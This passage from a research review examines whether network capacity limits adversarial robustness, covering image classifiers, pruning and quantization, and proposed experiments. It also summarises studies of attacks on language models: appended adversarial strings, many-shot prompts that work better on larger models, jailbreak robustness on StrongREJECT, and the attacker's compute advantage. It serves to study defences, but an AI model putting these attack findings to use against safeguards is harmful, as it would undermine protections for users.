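The fits also differ on what would help most. At 10<sup>25</sup> operations, one predicts a loss of 0.61 with pictures from a good generator. More parameters and pictures could lower that by at most 0.05, whereas perfect pictures would lower the floor by 0.08. In another fit, more parameters and pictures could lower the loss by 0.08, and perfect pictures would lower the floor by 0.03. So even this large study doesn't show whether picture quality or the scale of training is the tighter limit.

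Some of the best network's remaining errors may not be real errors, because people also mislabel many of the same pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the network got wrong, and on average they labelled only about 64% correctly. If people labelled all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

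In 727 of the pictures, the attack seemed to have removed any clear sign of the original class. Many of these were ambiguous, but in 39% of them the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the picture look like another class. A robust rule shouldn't have to assign such a picture to its original class.

Leaving out those 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The estimate for people is somewhat too high, since pictures stayed in the test partly because people had labelled them correctly. The comparison also doesn't show how people would do against an attack designed for them, because this attack targeted the network. Even so, people can still recognize most of the remaining pictures, while the network mislabels about one in five.

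*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares a wider range of vision models. On average, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the attack success rate by about 13.4%, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by about 3.2%. These results seem to favor larger models, but most of the attacks used random changes, masks, distortions or unusual artistic styles, and none used gradients to find the worst change. Some models trained on smaller, carefully chosen datasets also did better than others trained on far more data.

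### Language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of model size from that of adversarial training. It tested ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several newer Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were binary classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacker could add a short string of text to the input, and an attack counted as successful only if the model had answered correctly without the string.

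Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. When Pythia models classified film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews, but not on spam.

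In the most telling task, Pythia models had to judge whether the first word of a prompt was longer than the second. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The correct rule is to count the letters, and a model with billions of parameters has ample capacity for that, so its failures must have a cause other than limited capacity.

A larger model's extra ability can even help an attacker. Some attacks fill a prompt with examples of bad behavior, and Howe and colleagues cite research in which these attacks often worked better on larger models. Being good at learning from examples in a prompt makes a model more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

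Adversarial training had a much larger and more consistent effect than model size. On several tasks, five rounds of training reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. So even the smallest models had enough capacity to learn a rule that defeated nearly all attacks of the kind used in training.

Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each example took more to process. This suggests that size made the rule easier to learn from limited data. The smaller models reached the same level after training on more examples, so the result doesn't show that they were too small to represent the rule.

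Moving the attacker's text produced a result that fits the conjecture better. During training, this text always came at the end of the prompt. When Howe and colleagues moved it to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly with further training or stopped improving. A small model may have had room only for a narrow rule about the end of the prompt. But larger models also learn more from ordinary text before adversarial training, which could instead explain why they generalized better. When the attacker's text came at the beginning, adversarial training did not reliably protect models of any size.

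On StrongREJECT, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the robustness of Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size. These models had already undergone safety training, and Howe and colleagues think this explains the trend, because larger models learn more from each safety training example.

They also compared how much computation attack and defence require. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continues far beyond the sizes tested, attacking a model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

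### How many bits must an adversary control?

Attack success rates are hard to compare across models and tasks. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025; first released in 2023) measures vulnerability in bits instead. A model's attack resistance, χ, is the number of input bits an adversary must control to dictate one bit of the output. A lower χ means the model is easier to control.

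In the main tests, the adversary could change the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. If the list has *d* numbers of *p* bits each, the adversary controls *dp* bits. Each output token is one of *V* possibilities and so takes log<sub>2</sub> *V* bits to specify. If control of one input token is enough to dictate κ output tokens, then

$$\chi=\frac{dp}{\kappa\log_2 V}$$

For the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, *d* is 512 and *p* is 16, so the adversary controls 8,192 bits. These bits were enough to dictate about 24 tokens of output at 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits. The attack resistance is therefore 8,192/378, or about 21.7.

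| Model | Parameters | Output tokens dictated per input token | Attack resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 27 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 78 | 26.8 |

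Within the Pythia family, the number of parameters rises 40-fold while attack resistance stays between 15 and 25, with no clear trend. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of parameters and the same *d*, but one has almost twice the resistance of the other, probably because of their training.

The smallest Pythia model had a resistance of about 8 when the adversary could only replace whole tokens. Replacing a token gives the adversary far fewer bits than changing its internal numbers, but each of those bits has more effect. Fort suggests this is because the model learned from real tokens and had never seen arbitrary internal numbers.

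The resistance can't fall below 1 for an adversary who can force any output. This follows from counting, because *B* bits allow at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> different inputs, which can produce at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> different outputs. This is similar to comparing the number of networks with the number of tables, except that here the bits are in the input instead of the parameters.

Fort takes the results as support for the theory that adversarial examples come from a mismatch between large inputs and small outputs. This mismatch is very large for image classifiers. Within the usual limit on perturbation size, an adversary can turn one CIFAR-10 picture into about 10<sup>3,780</sup> others. The adversary therefore controls roughly 12,600 bits of the input, while the classifier's answer contains only 3.3 bits. The very high-dimensional regions that Salvatore and colleagues found in image classifiers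 also fit this theory.

But a person is rarely fooled by the same picture, despite also receiving the adversary's 12,600 bits and giving a 3.3-bit answer. The mismatch gives the adversary many choices but doesn't guarantee that any of them works.

The measure has other limits as an explanation of adversarial examples. The changes to the internal numbers didn't have to be small, and the outputs were mostly random strings that ordinary prompts wouldn't produce. The formula also counts all 16 bits of every number, although the model may use fewer. If the smallest Pythia model used only 4, its resistance would be about 5 instead of 22. The figures are best for comparing models, and they suggest that extra parameters add little protection.

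### Making a trained network smaller

If a robust rule takes more bits than an ordinary one, shrinking a robust network should reduce its robustness before its ordinary accuracy. The two most common ways to shrink a network are pruning, which removes parameters, and quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits.

Barsbey and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both ordinary and robust accuracy fell as they removed more of the network. When they retrained the network after pruning to recover the lost accuracy, robust accuracy fell much faster than ordinary accuracy, as the conjecture predicts.

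Their other experiments suggest a different cause. Networks in which a few neurons or directions dominated were already fragile before pruning removed any parameters. In one test on handwritten digits, the researchers kept the overall size of the first layer's weights fixed, and robust accuracy still fell sharply as the layer became easier to compress.

A layer can become more fragile with the same number of weights if its effect is concentrated in fewer directions. A layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the sum of the squares of these amounts measures the overall size of its weights. Suppose the sum is 100. If the layer spreads its effect evenly over 100 directions, it multiplies a change in any of them by 1. If it spreads its effect evenly over only 4 directions, it multiplies a change in any of those by 5, since 4 × 5² = 100. An adversary who pushes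 along one of the 4 directions then gets five times the effect from the same change.

This explanation also suggests how to prune with less damage. Barsbey and colleagues trained a network so that its strongest filters had more equal weights, and chose how much to prune from each layer individually. For the same total pruning, the network kept more of its ordinary and robust accuracy, so the number of remaining parameters doesn't determine how much robustness the network keeps.

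Balda and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that networks are more robust when their weights are approximately sparse, meaning that a few large weights dominate. They prove a bound on how many more mistakes an attacked network makes on new inputs than on its training inputs, and the bound is tighter for sparser networks. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, adversarial training also made the weights sparser. But the bound is only useful for a network that is already robust on its training data. It doesn't imply that making a fragile network sparser will protect it, so it is compatible with the results of Barsbey and colleagues.

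The proof also contains an argument against the conjecture. If a linear classifier stays right by a wide margin on its training data even after the worst permitted change, small errors in its weights won't alter its answers there, so we can delete many of the smallest weights or round the rest. The wider the margin, the fewer weights the shortened copy needs. A classifier with a wide margin under attack can therefore have a shorter description than one that is only just right. This shows that robustness can make compression easier, but not that the shortest robust rule is as short as the shortest ordinary one.

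Other studies of pruning also disagree. Barsbey and colleagues cite some in which sparser networks were more robust and others in which the effect depended on the amount and type of pruning. In one 2025 study, moderate sparsity improved robustness but extreme sparsity reduced it. They also cite a comparison in which pruning methods designed to preserve robustness did only slightly better than removing the smallest weights.

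Quantization would be a more direct test of the conjecture because it reduces the number of bits without removing connections. A network with 79 million parameters can store at most about 1.26 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter, and 316 million at 4. Barsbey and colleagues recommend combining moderate pruning with quantization or distillation, but their experiments don't measure how quantization affects robust accuracy.

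### How to isolate capacity

Comparisons between existing models can't isolate the effect of capacity because larger models usually differ in other ways too. They are often trained on more or better data and with more computation. Their designs may also spread information differently across layers, which matters if concentrated weights cause fragility.

It is hard to define a fair attack for comparing models of different sizes. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took a similar number of attack steps to fool, so by that measure the larger ones were no safer. But each step takes more computation on a larger model, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power would succeed less often against it. This protects the larger model in practice, but it doesn't mean that the model has stored a better rule.

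A useful experiment would start with a task where we know how long the robust rule is. Prach and Lampert's task, with its 22-bit strings and revealing extra number, is suitable. Researchers could train networks of several sizes on all 4.2 million strings, with and without the extra number, so that no network lacks data. They would use two versions of the task:

1. Coin flips decide the answers, so the robust rule takes 4.2 million bits.
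2. The answer is whether the first two bits match, so the robust rule is very short.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with about 580,000 parameters could store half of the coin-flip table. By the counting bound, it should get at least about 11% of the answers wrong when the extra number is missing and none wrong when it is present. The same network should have no trouble with the second version. If both predictions held, researchers would know what a real shortage of capacity looks like in a trained network.

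Researchers could then look for the same signs on photographs. They would train one network design at several widths on a practically unlimited supply of pictures until robust accuracy stopped rising, and strengthen the attack until doing so produced no new errors. People would check the attacked pictures and remove those that no longer showed their original class. If capacity is the limit, robust accuracy should level off at a different value for each width, and the smaller networks should fail under attack on their training pictures as well as on new ones.

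Varying the precision of the parameters would show whether the number of bits or the number of connections matters. A network with 80 million parameters at 16 bits each has the same storage limit as one with 320 million at 4 bits each. If the total number of bits limits robustness, the two should level off at about the same robust accuracy. If the network with more parameters does clearly better, its extra connections probably matter more than its storage.

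Finally, the researchers could train the smallest network to imitate the most robust large one. If it succeeded, the robust rule must fit in the small network, and the small network's earlier failures came from training. If it failed, the rule might be too long to fit, or training might be unable to find settings that work.
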